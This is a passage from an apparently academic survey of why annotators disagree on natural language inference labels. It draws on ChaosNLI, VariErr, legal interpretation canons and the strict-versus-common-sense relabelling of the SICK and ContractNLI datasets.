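These pairs looked equally disputed with five labels each, but very different with a hundred. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, give examples from MNLI. In one, the premise is that 58 percent of a hospital company's beds are empty, and the hypothesis is the same claim with "said the report" added. Three of the five original annotators chose entailment and two chose neutral, but in ChaosNLI 97 of 100 annotators chose entailment.

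Sometimes the most common label changed in ChaosNLI. Another premise says that Jahangir's wife built something for her father, "who served as Mughal Prime Minister", and the hypothesis is that her husband held that office. Three of the original five annotators chose contradiction, two chose entailment and nobody chose neutral. In ChaosNLI, neutral got 45 votes, contradiction 31 and entailment 24.

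Jiang and de Marneffe studied why people disagreed on 450 ChaosNLI pairs from MNLI and 60 other MNLI pairs on which no label had a majority. They found ten sources of disagreement in three classes: uncertainty about what the sentences mean, gaps in the guidelines, and annotators' own habits. The counts below are for pairs with 100 labels, and a pair can have more than one source. Jiang and de Marneffe did not sort the sources by strictness, so the fourth column is an interpretation of their examples.

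| Class | Source | Example | Mainly a matter of | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence meaning | Lexical | Technological advances come in waves, so advances in electronics do | Ambiguity | 124 |
| Sentence meaning | Implicature | A village sells some of the most authentic papyrus, so it is the only place that sells authentic papyrus | Plain or formal reading | 24 |
| Sentence meaning | Presupposition | "What changed?", so nothing changed | Plain or formal reading | 12 |
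| Sentence meaning | Probabilistic enrichment | Sir James nodded when someone called a thing absurd, so he thinks it is absurd | Strictness | 165 |
| Sentence meaning | Imperfection | "profit rather", so our profit has not been good | Ambiguity | 22 |
| Guidelines | Coreference | Her father was Prime Minister, so her husband was | Ambiguity, sometimes strictness | 75 |
| Guidelines | Temporal reference | They can't restrict the timing of a release after it is issued, so they can't restrict it | Ambiguity | 12 |
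| Guidelines | Interrogative hypothesis | "How did you get it?", so "How did you get your hands on this object?" | An undefined task | 15 |
| Annotator behaviour | Accommodating added content | The beds are empty, so the beds are empty, "said the report" | Strictness or inattention | 51 |
| Annotator behaviour | High overlap | It sounds convincing in the townsfolk's mouths, so the townsfolk think it sounds convincing | Error | 8 |

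The most common source of disagreement, probabilistic enrichment, also depends most directly on how strict annotators are. Of 100 annotators, 63 inferred from the nod that Sir James agreed, 35 chose neutral and two chose contradiction. All of them could have understood the sentences in the same way and thought agreement equally likely, but set different thresholds for how likely a conclusion must be to follow. It is harder to tell whether disagreements about coreference come from strictness. Taking both sentences to concern the same term of office adds a background assumption, but an annotator who doesn't make it may think that the text is ambiguous.

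Readers accept some additions more readily than others. Only seven out of 100 accepted a hypothesis that added "all year round" to a premise about where to hire windsurfing equipment, while 32 accepted one that changed "current history" to "current American history". Jiang and de Marneffe suggest that people overlook an addition more readily when it is not the main point of the sentence. Overlooking additions may be harmless in conversation, but they warn that it causes problems when developers use NLI labels to check summaries, because a summary should not cite a report that the original never mentioned.

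The same split of votes can also arise in different ways. The 63 votes for Sir James agreeing might reflect a probability that most annotators share and each round to a label. In the example about restricting the timing of a release, people first have to decide whether the hypothesis is about the time before or after the release. Those who pick "after" are certain that the hypothesis follows, and those who pick "before" are unsure. In such a case, the share of votes for entailment does not measure how likely any individual thinks the hypothesis is.

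These explanations come from linguists who read the sentences, not from the annotators who chose the labels. One person developed the categories, and a second then applied them to 110 pairs. Their agreement was 0.69 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. Identifying a possible cause of disagreement also doesn't show that it had much effect. On 13% of the pairs marked for probabilistic enrichment, at least 80 annotators still chose the same label.

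### Which disagreements are mistakes?

If a label is a mistake, a reviewer should be able to see that. VariErr, a 2024 dataset by Leon Weber-Genzel and colleagues, applies this idea to 500 ChaosNLI pairs from MNLI. Annotators explained their labels, and a second round of judging separated errors from labels that somebody could reasonably defend.

Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, reports on 333 VariErr pairs that received more than one label in the first round. In the second round, reviewers identified at least one label as an error in 117 pairs (35%) and accepted every label in the other 65%. Discarding the minority label as noise would therefore have removed a defensible answer in most of these pairs. However, the reviewers had their own standards of what follows, and one who was content with a likely conclusion might have accepted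 a label that a logician would reject.

AmbiEnt, a 2023 collection annotated by linguists, covers a narrower kind of legitimate variation. For each ambiguous sentence, the annotators recorded a set of labels and rewrote the sentence to show which meaning leads to each label. For example, "Employees who have signed may take a laptop home" would become "only employees who have signed" for one label and "employees who have signed, and perhaps others" for another. After such a rewrite, two readers who share a standard should agree. If they still disagree, the cause may be how strictly each judges what follows. Rewriting can't resolve the disagreement about Sir James, because the meaning of "nod" is already clear to everyone.

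Chathuri Jayaweera and Bonnie Dorr argued in 2025 that detecting ambiguity should be a central task in NLI research. A detector would let developers spend their annotation budget on the pairs that need many labels. Jiang and de Marneffe had already trained a classifier to mark disputed pairs as "complicated". In a test, it flagged 492 of the 771 disputed pairs and wrongly flagged 321 of the 1,185 others. Their "complicated" label covers every kind of dispute, so a developer can't tell from a flag whether to clarify the sentence or the standard.

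### Are people disagreeing about logic?

Words such as "not", "every" and "most" change what follows from a sentence in ways that logicians can describe exactly. "Some dogs bark" implies "some animals bark", because replacing "dogs" with a more general word keeps the sentence true. "No dogs bark" implies "no puppies bark" but not "no animals bark", because the replacement has to be more specific. Linguists call the first pattern upward monotonicity and the second downward monotonicity. If annotators disagree because only some of them follow the logic, they should disagree more about sentence pairs that contain such words.

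Choi tested this on the 3,113 ChaosNLI pairs. A program marked each sentence for negation, quantifiers and monotonicity, and Choi measured disagreement by the entropy of the labels:

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

Here p_i is the share of annotators who chose label i. Entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and about 1.58 when the three labels are equally common. The pair about empty beds has an entropy of 0.19, and the pair about Sir James has an entropy of 1.06.

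Hypotheses without a word that reverses or blocks the upward pattern were somewhat less disputed than the rest. If we draw one hypothesis at random from each group, the one without such a word is more likely to have the lower entropy, by about 28 percentage points. Choi checked 300 of the program's decisions by hand and found that its mistakes could, in the worst case, shrink this difference to almost nothing.

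The difference between the groups is also a poor guide to individual pairs. Sorting hypotheses by monotonicity explained between 3.3% and 3.6% of the variation in entropy, and using all 20 of the program's features for both sentences explained 5%. Whether a pair came from SNLI or MNLI shifted entropy by about 0.25 bits, compared with 0.03 bits for the logical words.

In VariErr, at least one explanation cited a conflict of logical structure for 23% of the pairs with these words in the hypothesis and 21% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most disagreement about ordinary sentences therefore probably does not come from mistakes with "not" and "every". However, the program ignores the logic of conditionals, where a reader may hear "if" as "only if". ChaosNLI also contains only pairs that had already divided annotators, so the percentages might differ in a broader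 sample.

None of this measures strictness, which is whether an annotator requires a conclusion to be certain or accepts one that is only likely. The hypothesis that Sir James thinks a thing absurd contains none of the logical words the program searches for, and the "can't" in its premise has no bearing on what his nod means. Yet strict and lenient annotators label the pair differently. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators accept likely conclusions and 40 do not. They will split over any pair whose hypothesis is likely but unproven, whether or not it contains "every". Logical words could then explain very little of the disagreement even if strictness explained most of it.

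Choi also had only the totals for each pair, not each annotator's labels, and so could not check whether the same people kept choosing neutral. To test for strictness, researchers would have to follow individual annotators across many pairs, or have people with a stricter standard relabel pairs that ordinary readers have already labelled, as one group did with the SICK dataset.

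## How do lawyers decide what follows from a text?

A developer who wants closer reading than crowdworkers provide might hire lawyers. Lawyers read closely, but they also apply rules that neither ordinary readers nor logicians use. Some of these rules define words. In Quebec law, an "automobile" moves by mechanical force, while a "vehicle" can move by mechanical or human force (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025, *JUDGEBERT*). A bicycle is therefore a vehicle but not an automobile, although many people use the two words interchangeably.

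Earlier rulings also affect how courts read a text. Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson (2008), in *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation*, describe a dispute over metal fragments that a trucking company had left in cattle feed. In 2007 a federal court in Kansas held that the metal was unambiguously "pollution" under the company's insurance policy. The court followed decisions of the state's supreme court, although courts elsewhere had read similar clauses more narrowly.

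Lawyers also have rules for unclear wording and insufficient evidence. Courts generally read an unclear insurance policy in the policyholder's favour. French law presumes good faith, so anyone who alleges bad faith has to prove it. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a court finding that a growing rent debt is not enough to prove bad faith.

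Rules like these affect labels because a court usually can't answer "neutral". If a policy leaves open whether an injury counts as pollution, a logician can leave the question unresolved, but a judge still has to decide whether the insurer pays. A lawyer who annotates the same way may choose "entailment" because one side would probably win in court, even though the text doesn't settle the question.

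### Vehicles in the park

The standard example of legal interpretation is a rule against vehicles in the park, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made famous in the 1950s. Hart held that a general term has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of uncertain cases. A car is in the core of "vehicle", while a bicycle is probably in the penumbra.

American lawyers disagree about how much weight to give a law's wording. *Statutory Interpretation From the Outside* (Tobia, Slocum and Nourse, 2022) describes textualism as the view that a judge should follow the ordinary meaning of the words and consider other evidence only if that meaning is indeterminate. A purposivist judge weighs ordinary meaning alongside what the legislature was trying to achieve. Suppose the council passed the park rule to protect people on foot. The memorial in the last row comes from Hart's critic Lon Fuller.

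| | Textual reading | Purposive reading |
|---|---|---|
| A family car | Banned | Banned |
| A child's stroller | Allowed, because people don't ordinarily call it a vehicle | Allowed, because it endangers nobody |
| An ambulance answering a call | Banned, unless another rule exempts it | Allowed, because keeping it out would harm the people the rule protects |
| A military truck on a plinth as a war memorial | Arguably banned, because it is still a truck | Allowed, because it never moves |

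On the formal reading, the ambulance is an easy case. If no vehicle may enter and an ambulance is a vehicle, an ambulance may not enter. The purposivist rejects this conclusion even though it follows logically from the words. Logic can't settle the stroller case until someone decides whether a stroller is a vehicle. *Legal linguistic templates and the tension between legal knowledge representation and reasoning* makes a similar point, that when laws are translated into logical formulas, an expert has to choose one interpretation before anyone can reason with the formula, though most provisions should cause no controversy.

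The answers in the purposive column also depend on which purpose the judge assumes. If the council wanted to reduce exhaust fumes, an electric car might be acceptable.

Textualists do not necessarily read words literally. In a 2020 dissent, Justice Brett Kavanaugh of the US Supreme Court used the park rule as an example, noting that a stroller is literally a vehicle but is not what people ordinarily mean by the word. Some legal texts come with instructions to consider both wording and purpose. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which *The defocalizing effect of international courts* quotes, requires readers to take a treaty's words in their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose.

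### An inference that logic does not allow

Judges often justify their readings with canons, which are general rules for interpreting wording. Under the canon *expressio unius est exclusio alterius*, when a statute lists things explicitly, anything missing from the list falls outside it. Tobia and colleagues illustrate this with a mother who tells her daughter Sally that she may have a cookie and a scoop of ice cream. Sally should conclude that she may not have a candy bar. If M(x) means that Sally may have x, her mother has told her

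M(cookie) ∧ M(ice cream).

This does not entail ¬M(candy bar), since Sally's mother might allow all three. The canon supplies the missing premise that Sally may have nothing else.

The canon doesn't suit every list. If Sally's mother tells her not to hit, kick or bite her brother, Sally can't conclude that pinching is fine. According to Tobia and colleagues, courts and scholars haven't yet identified what separates the two cases. One plausible difference is the default, since children usually need permission for sweets, whereas hurting a brother is wrong whether or not anyone lists the method.

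This is why a lawyer reading the laptop policy would first ask whether staff need permission by default to take equipment home. If they do, the canon probably excludes Ana. If they don't, it gives much weaker support for excluding her.

Another canon, *ejusdem generis*, limits general words at the end of a list to things of the same kind as the listed items. In 1931 the US Supreme Court held that a law against transporting stolen vehicles did not cover an aeroplane. The law listed cars, trucks, wagons and motorcycles, then added any other self-propelled vehicle "not designed for running on rails", which arguably describes an aeroplane. Here the lawyer concludes less than the words alone would allow, rather than more than they support, as with Sally's list.

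Critics have long suspected that judges can use canons to reach whatever result they like. Karl Llewellyn argued in 1950 that for virtually every canon a judge might cite on appeal, an equally applicable one would lead to the opposite result. Martínez (2025) tested this in *Traditional and Computational Canons* with 2,373 lawyers and 4,533 non-lawyers, using 180 real disputes in which a judge had claimed to follow the plain meaning by preferring one canon to another. In a typical case, about three-quarters of participants chose the same reading, and the court had chosen that reading in four cases out of five. The canons are therefore less arbitrary than Llewellyn thought, although a sizeable minority still preferred the other reading.

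### Do ordinary readers already use these rules?

If ordinary readers follow the canons without training, a lawyer adds less to a crowdworker's reading than one might expect from the canons' Latin names. Tobia and colleagues showed 4,500 Americans short provisions designed to trigger fourteen canons. Different groups read the provisions as laws, company rules or abstract rules with made-up words. The main analysis used only each person's first answer, to prevent earlier questions from influencing the results.

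Participants followed many of the canons. They generally took "his" to cover people of any gender, and in the laws and company rules they took a ban on setting off "a rocket" to cover several rockets. They were more divided over whether "her" covers everyone. Lawyers and logicians take the "or" in "property or buildings" to mean either or both, but many participants chose "both" and many others chose "either, but not both". Law students just starting a course on legislation gave largely the same answers as the wider public. These results suggest that several canons describe ordinary reading, though new students are not a good substitute for practising lawyers.

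Courts can also be more literal than ordinary readers. Ordinary listeners don't take "Everybody went to Paris" to mean every person alive. But in 1997 the US Supreme Court held that "any other term of imprisonment" in a federal sentencing law included state sentences, reasoning that "any" naturally has a broad meaning. On words like these, an annotator who follows the courts would be closer to the formal reading than a crowdworker would.

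In *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (2022), Hannikainen and colleagues studied whether people rely on the letter of a rule or its spirit, with 5,794 participants across all their studies. In a survey experiment covering 15 countries, people relied mainly on the letter when deciding whether someone had broken a rule, though how strongly they did so varied widely between countries. Legal experts were more inclined than lay people to disregard their moral view of the act, so they kept closer to the text.

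This finding is compatible with Tobia and colleagues' conclusion that ordinary people interpret rules non-literally, because the two studies concern different steps. A person can first take "a rocket" to include several rockets, and then apply the rule on that reading even to someone who set off rockets for a good reason. An annotator could likewise be flexible about wording and strict about exceptions.

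Hannikainen and colleagues also had people play a two-player game without communicating. When the players had an incentive to coordinate, they kept closer to a rule's literal meaning, presumably because it was easiest to agree on. Annotators whose pay depends on matching each other are in a similar position, so they may start to favour literal readings. Their agreement would then rise even if the developer wanted them to consider the text's purpose.

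### How much agreement do readers expect?

Solan and colleagues tested whether people know when others read a contract differently. They questioned 120 members of the public in a park and 64 judges at a conference. In one scenario, workers at a sand company develop a lung disease after inhaling contaminated sand. In the other, builders at a ski resort set off dynamite, and the shock damages a nearby house. Participants said whether "pollution" or "earth movement" had caused the harm, and estimated how many people out of 100 would agree with them. Each cell shows the share who chose an answer, followed by the average share they expected to agree. Judges estimated agreement among other judges.

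| | Yes | No | Can't decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution, lay people | 45% / 61% | 42% / 63% | 13% / 38% |
| Pollution, judges | 12% / 70% | 61% / 69% | 27% / 77% |
| Earth movement, lay people | 40% / 67% | 40% / 63% | 20% / 37% |
| Earth movement, judges | 23% / 71% | 71% / 73% | 6% / 79% |

Judges agreed with each other more than lay people did, but those in the minority still thought they were in the majority. Only four of the 33 judges who read about the sand called it pollution, and those four expected, on average, about 70% of judges to agree with them. The judges saw only a version in which "yes" would spare the insurer from paying, so their preference for "no" may partly reflect the legal habit of reading policies in the policyholder's favour. Among lay people, who saw both versions, it made no difference which side the answer helped.

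Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues (2023) repeated the test in *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation*, using 1,380 recruits and 46 groups of insurance scenarios. In one scenario, a policy covers damage from winds of at least 55 mph, and such a wind drives waves into a house. On the scenarios written to be controversial, people overestimated agreement by about 15 percentage points.

Waldon and colleagues admit to the same bias. In scenarios they believed the insurance clearly did not cover, only 72% of answers were "no". They also used such scenarios as attention checks, but excluded participants only if they gave unexpected answers to both of their check questions. A developer who screens annotators with a single "obvious" item could remove careful people who read it differently.

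Warning people about the bias may not help much. Solan and colleagues cite an experiment in which students who had learned about it showed it anyway. They recommend that judges treat disagreement between courts as evidence that a term is ambiguous, and consider it better evidence than one judge's confidence. By the same reasoning, collecting a second label is better than asking an annotator how sure they are.

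*Interpreting Contracts via Surveys and Experiments* (Ben-Shahar and Strahilevitz, 2017) proposes that courts settle disputed contract terms by surveying representative respondents and adopting the majority's reading. However, respondents may not want that authority. *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People* (Tobia, Slocum and Nourse, 2023) reports that lay people defer to legal experts' interpretations, so an ordinary reader asked what a legal term means may sometimes refer the question to a lawyer.

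### Disagreement between legal annotators

Legally trained annotators often disagree about labels. Three researchers on the French project, all trained in civil law, judged whether passages from court decisions applied an article of the Civil Code without naming it. The first two labelled 1,015 pairs of passage and article and disagreed on 339 (33.4%), with a kappa of 0.33. The first annotator said yes to 50% of the pairs, and the second to 67%.

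The third then ruled on the disputed pairs, siding with the first annotator 73.5% of the time and answering no 92.6% of the time. Combining these figures with the annotators' totals gives the following breakdown:

| | Disputed pairs | Third annotator: yes | Third annotator: no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first said yes | 83 | 9 | 74 |
| Only the second said yes | 256 | 16 | 240 |

The third annotator nearly always said no, regardless of which of the other two had said yes. The final labels on the disputed pairs therefore follow a stricter standard than either of the first two annotators applied. A developer who uses a third expert to break ties may get that expert's standard instead of a compromise.

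These annotators would probably disagree less than 33.4% of the time on ordinary material. OpenAI's o3 model had marked every pair as a likely match, so the sample contained many difficult pairs. On 100 other pairs that o3 had rejected, the first two annotators disagreed only twice.

In one disputed passage, a court used the Civil Code's phrase for incomplete written proof. Both annotators recognised the phrase, and the second thought the court was applying the relevant Civil Code article. The first disagreed because the case concerned consumer credit, which has its own code and rules of proof.

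*AGB-DE* (Braun and Matthes, 2024) describes a similar problem in Germany, where five consumer lawyers labelled 3,764 contract clauses as valid or potentially void. In an initial trial on a small subset, two of the lawyers agreed on 76% of their legal assessments. Every disagreement found was about how to interpret a law or court ruling, not what the clause meant. Many involved deliberately vague legal terms. For example, German law voids clauses with "unreasonably long" payment deadlines, and what counts as unreasonable has changed since people relied on posted letters and slow bank transfers.

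The lawyers agreed on how to read such terms and added a rule that doubtful cases should be decided in the consumer's favour. This should make the labels more consistent, but the rule is a choice about whom to protect, and a company's lawyers could apply the opposite rule just as consistently. Only one lawyer labelled each clause in the full dataset, so we can't tell from the published labels how much agreement improved.

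Even with shared guidelines, some legal readers are more generous than others. Beauchemin and colleagues asked five law students to rate how well simplified versions of 297 insurance texts kept their legal meaning, on a scale from 1 to 10. Three students gave more 10s, and the other two gave more 1s. Their agreement was only slightly better than chance (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.10). The students saw each text without the rest of the contract, so they may have differed partly in how much context they filled in.

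The dataset averages the five scores. If three students give a simplification 9 and two give it 1, the average is 5.8, which falls in the range for "seems imprecise", even though three students thought it accurate, two thought it plainly wrong, and none thought it merely imprecise.

Missing context also lowered agreement in *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023), by Xu, Santosh and colleagues. Two specialists in human rights law read the facts of 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For each article allegedly violated, they highlighted the facts that supported their prediction of the outcome. Their average kappa across 76 case-article pairs was 0.24. For allegations missing from the court's database, which tend to be secondary ones, it was 0.09, compared with 0.28 for the rest. It was also lower for the article on fair trials, which has many parts. The specialists said they needed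 to know which part the applicant had relied on and whether the allegation was a main one, so better instructions might have raised agreement more than greater legal expertise would have.

How often annotators agree can depend on which law they apply. In *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024), Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues asked three people with backgrounds in criminal law, criminology and European law whether 100 hateful tweets were prosecutable. Average kappa was 0.19 under Greek law, 0.42 under Italian law and 0.43 under UK law. One tweet demanded the deportation of "them all" and added a hashtag about building a wall. Two annotators thought the wording did not necessarily show a racial motive. The third considered the political climate and the reference to the US–Mexico border, and judged the tweet prosecutable. Korre and colleagues conclude that guidelines should state whether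 annotators should consider such context.

### What a legal expert can settle

A lawyer can tell a developer that a bicycle is a vehicle in Quebec, which rulings bind a court, and who has to prove bad faith. A label such as "a consumer could successfully challenge this clause" requires this kind of knowledge, which crowdworkers can't be expected to have, however carefully they read.

But the developer still has to choose which country's law applies, how much context counts and whom to favour in cases of doubt. The developer must also decide whether the label records what the text means or who would win in court. Without instructions, a lawyer will make these choices alone and, if the judges Solan and colleagues studied are typical, will expect other lawyers to make the same ones.

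Legal defaults have no obvious role for most texts that an AI model summarises or answers questions about. A summary of a news story, for example, involves no policyholder whom a default would protect. A developer who hires lawyers to label such work probably wants only their reluctance to assume what a text leaves out. Other annotators can also follow a strict standard, and relabelling the same items measures its effect more directly, as researchers have done with ContractNLI, a dataset of inference questions about contracts.

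The developer might tell the lawyer to read the laptop policy on the assumption that staff need permission to take equipment home. The lawyer could then reasonably label "Ana may not take a laptop home" as entailment. If the developer asked only what the policy establishes, the same lawyer could read it just as carefully and label the same sentence neutral.

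## What changes when the same items are labelled by a stricter standard?

To learn how often a label depends on the standard, as it does in Ana's case, researchers have to keep the sentences the same and change only the standard. Two groups have come close by relabelling existing collections, one of sentences based on picture captions and the other of contracts.

The captions are in SICK (Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge), which has 9,927 pairs of simple English sentences. Five crowdworkers labelled each pair after seeing a short example of each label, and the majority label was used. Kalouli and colleagues, whose fields include linguistics, philosophy and mathematics, first tried to correct these labels by writing guidelines that would give every pair one right answer. They gave up because many answers depended on whether the annotator was reading strictly or loosely.

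Kalouli and colleagues proposed a scale that runs from nonsensical labels, such as saying that "the woman is walking" entails "the woman is sitting", to strict logic, where each pair should have a single label. Common sense, meaning what "a person on the street" would say, lies between them and is a range because ordinary people differ. An annotator chooses a place on the scale, called a stance, and gives the label that fits there, so a pair can have more than one label.

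Under a strict logical standard, the pair about cutting and slicing a tomato is neutral, but most people would label it an entailment by common sense. The same is true of "A group of people is on a beach" and "A group of people is near the sea", which is neutral under the strict standard because the beach could be on a lake. When the premise is about three boys jumping in leaves and the hypothesis is about three kids, the label is entailment under both standards.

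Moving along this scale can change several things at once. Someone who accepts that a surfer on a "big" wave is on a "huge" one is being relaxed about wording, while someone who accepts that a man cooking a breaded pork chop is frying it is relying on how people usually cook them. Kalouli and colleagues also place judges at the logical end with mathematicians and logicians, although judges apply defaults and purposes that logicians do not.

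### Two labels for each pair

Kalouli and colleagues used five rule-based inference programs to label the easier pairs. They accepted an entailment or contradiction label when at least three programs matched the original crowd's label, and a neutral label when all five did. They assumed that these labels were right under both stances, since the programs represented logic and the crowd represented common sense. Three members of the group labelled each of the remaining 3,138 pairs by hand, about a third of the collection.

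| Labels on the 3,138 pairs | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original crowd | 1,329 | 478 | 1,331 |
| Common sense | 1,218 | 1,183 | 625 |
| Logic | 1,063 | 1,161 | 802 |

The two lower rows leave out 112 pairs that were ungrammatical or absurd.

The common-sense and logic labels differed on 307 pairs, about 10% of those labelled by hand and 3% of the whole collection. Logic produced 177 more neutral labels than common sense, so between 177 and 242 of the 307 pairs must have been neutral only under logic. The stricter standard therefore mostly turned entailments and contradictions into neutrals, but at least 65 pairs changed in some other way.

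The changes were also concentrated in particular kinds of sentence. In a trial set of 345 pairs, the group recorded what made each one difficult, such as an ambiguous word, a loosely used word or a need for world knowledge. They found no special difficulty in 254 pairs, and the two stances never differed on these. Based on the group's percentages, the stances differed on about 77 of the other 91. This contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the people who sorted the pairs had also labelled them and were more likely to record a difficulty for a pair they had argued over.

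Kalouli and colleagues expected complete agreement at the logical end of the scale, but kappa for the logic labels on the hand-labelled pairs was 0.635 (using a version of the measure for more than two annotators). Dagan and colleagues reported a similar kappa, 0.6, for RTE's much looser definition. The sentences were different, so we can't tell from these figures which definition produces more agreement, but trained annotators clearly still disagreed under the strict standard.

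### An assumption that mattered more than strictness

The logic labels include 802 neutrals, far fewer than the 1,331 in the original crowd labels, mainly because Kalouli and colleagues moved 699 pairs from neutral to contradiction. Under common sense, they made the same change to 713 pairs. In one pair relabelled under logic, the premise has a man, a woman and two girls walking on the beach, and the hypothesis has a man, a woman and two girls sitting there. The crowd chose neutral, and the new logic label is contradiction.

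The crowd was formally right about the sentences as written, because some people could be walking while others sit. The sentences contradict each other only if they describe the same people at the same moment, and the group's guidelines told annotators to assume this wherever they reasonably could. This assumption is part of B, the background a reader may add, and it probably explains most of the 699 changes. It therefore seems to have changed more labels than the move from common sense to logic did.

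The strict guidelines sometimes produced logic labels that were far from the formal reading. For "A man is dancing" and "A man is speaking", Kalouli and colleagues consider contradiction justified under their strict guidelines, but they consider neutral the natural common-sense label because people talk while they dance. A logician would also choose neutral, because a man who talks while dancing makes both sentences true.

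A developer who relabels old data with a stricter standard could easily change the background assumptions too. Comparing the new labels with the old ones would then mix the effects of the two changes. It is fairer to compare two sets of labels made under the same assumptions, so the 307 pairs are more informative here than the 1,176 on which the logic labels differ from the crowd's.

### When logic accepts more

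A pair can be neutral by common sense but not by logic, although Kalouli and colleagues remark that the pairs neutral by common sense are a subset of those neutral by logic. In one of their own examples, the premise is that a girl is eating a cupcake and the hypothesis is that a woman is eating one. They label this an entailment under logic, because a girl is female and they take "woman" to refer to gender, but neutral under common sense, because most people picture a child.

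The trial set had 12 pairs that depended on gender or age, and 11 of them received two labels. Going by the percentages, seven of the 11 were labelled entailment under logic, but under common sense five of those seven were labelled contradiction and two neutral. A person who applied the logic labels would have accepted seven conclusions that common sense does not support.

Logic probably does not explain these labels, however. If "woman" means an adult, a girl is not a woman, and a logician using that definition would reject the inference. The annotators had to choose a meaning before they could apply logic. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) has a clearer case of logic accepting more. Its 200 test items include an inference from a duty to tell the truth to a duty to "tell the truth or lie". This form of inference is valid in standard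 logics of obligation, whatever the obligation is, but almost nobody would say it.

### What older models learned from each set of labels

Kalouli and colleagues trained two language models, BERT and its 2019 successor RoBERTa, on the original labels, the logic labels or the common-sense labels. They then tested the models on the 149 pairs in SICK's test set that had different labels under the two stances. RoBERTa's answers matched the new labels at these rates:

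| RoBERTa trained on | Matched the logic label | Matched the common-sense label |
|---|---|---|
| Original crowd labels | 36.2% | 48.4% |
| Logic labels | 49.8% | 38.1% |
| Common-sense labels | 35.5% | 49.5% |

RoBERTa only partly learned the standard behind its training labels. Even when the training and test labels followed the same standard, it was right about half the time on a task with three possible answers. The result from training on the original labels is the most relevant to anyone who collects data without specifying a standard. The crowd workers who gave those labels weren't told to use common sense, but the model trained on their answers matched the common-sense labels almost as often as the model trained on the common-sense labels directly.

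On the full test set of 4,927 pairs, the effect nearly disappeared. Tested on logic labels, RoBERTa scored 87.9% after training on logic and 86.9% after training on common sense. Tested on common-sense labels, it scored 87.6% after training on logic and 87.4% after training on common sense, so training on logic was very slightly better on both. A developer looking only at overall accuracy would conclude that the choice of standard hardly mattered.

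The two training sets were also almost identical. Of the 307 pairs with two labels, 149 were in the test set, so at most 158 of the 4,500 training pairs can have had different labels. That difference was apparently enough to shift RoBERTa's accuracy on the disputed test pairs by 14 percentage points, although this amounts to only about 21 pairs.

The few people who designed the scale also assigned the labels, so the model may have learned their habits as well as a general standard. BERT and RoBERTa are also tiny compared with today's models, and their scores are mainly of historical interest. The relabelled collection is still used as a test. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (Torres-Moreno, Hermosillo-Valadez and Reig-Alamillo, 2026) used it for a simple classifier built on 17 linguistic features.

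### Relabelling contracts

Unlike SICK's short sentences, contracts are long, and a wrong inference from one can be expensive. For *ContractNLI*, Koreeda and Manning (2021) collected 607 non-disclosure agreements and compared each with the same 17 hypotheses, such as that the recipient may share some confidential information with employees. The contract either entailed each hypothesis, contradicted it or did not mention it.

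A researcher in computational linguistics chose the labels, with help from two crowdworkers on part of the data. Paralegals reviewed the wording of the hypotheses but did not label the contracts. The original labels are therefore closer to a careful plain reading than to a legal one, which fits the position Manning took in 2006.

In June 2026, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, relabelled part of this collection using definitions that a logic solver can apply. A solver is a program that checks whether a set of statements is satisfiable, meaning that they could all be true together. For a premise P and a hypothesis H:

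- Entailment: P ∧ ¬H is unsatisfiable, so P cannot be true while H is false.
- Contradiction: P ∧ H is unsatisfiable, so P and H cannot both be true.
- Neutral: everything else.

Ana's case is neutral under these definitions, as it is under the formal reading. Wang and colleagues point out that their neutral label covers two situations, one where the premise is about something else and one where it is relevant but the conclusion does not follow without an additional assumption.

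They changed 109 labels:

| Original label | Stricter label | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Neutral | 71 |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 18 |
| Neutral | Entailment | 14 |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 4 |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 1 |
| Contradiction | Entailment | 1 |

Under the stricter standard, 89 items became neutral and 18 stopped being neutral. Wang and colleagues write that they relabelled 400 examples, but their label totals (153 entailments, 52 contradictions and 295 neutrals) add up to 500. If 400 is right, 27% of the labels changed; if 500 is right, 22% did.

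Other figures in the paper support 500. The group later brought the dataset to 610 items by adding hypotheses that were all written to be entailed or contradicted. They report that the largest class makes up 48% of the final dataset, which matches 295 of 610 items. On that basis, the totals describe the new labels, and working backwards gives 210 original entailments, about a third of which became neutral. Only 8% of the 224 original neutrals changed.

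Strictness may not have caused all of these changes. Koreeda and Manning labelled whole contracts, which average more than 2,000 words and punctuation marks. Wang and colleagues quote only single-sentence premises and leave reasoning over whole documents to future work. An annotator who sees only one clause will sometimes think an assumption is missing when another page of the contract supplies it. Wang and colleagues' guidelines also told annotators to mark an example neutral, and flag it for review, if it was ambiguous, badly worded or dependent on a missing definition. Annotators may therefore have marked some examples neutral because they were unsure what the clause meant.

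Two annotators applying the strict guidelines agreed on 81.0% of items, with a kappa of 0.627, and a logician settled the rest. They disagreed mostly about whether an item was entailed or neutral. Their 19% disagreement rate is almost as large as the share of labels that changed, so another pair of annotators might well have changed a different set. But chance disagreement alone would be unlikely to move 89 labels towards neutral and only 18 away from it.

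### Is the missing link logical?

Wang and colleagues attribute the shift to unstated assumptions. They give two quite different examples of items that are neutral because an assumption is missing.

In the first, a clause requires the recipient to use confidential information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". The hypothesis is that the recipient must not use it for any purpose other than those stated in the agreement. Call the purpose of the disclosure d, and the set of purposes stated in the agreement S. The clause allows use only for d, whereas the hypothesis allows use only for purposes in S. Getting from one to the other takes the premise

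d ∈ S,

that is, that the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure.

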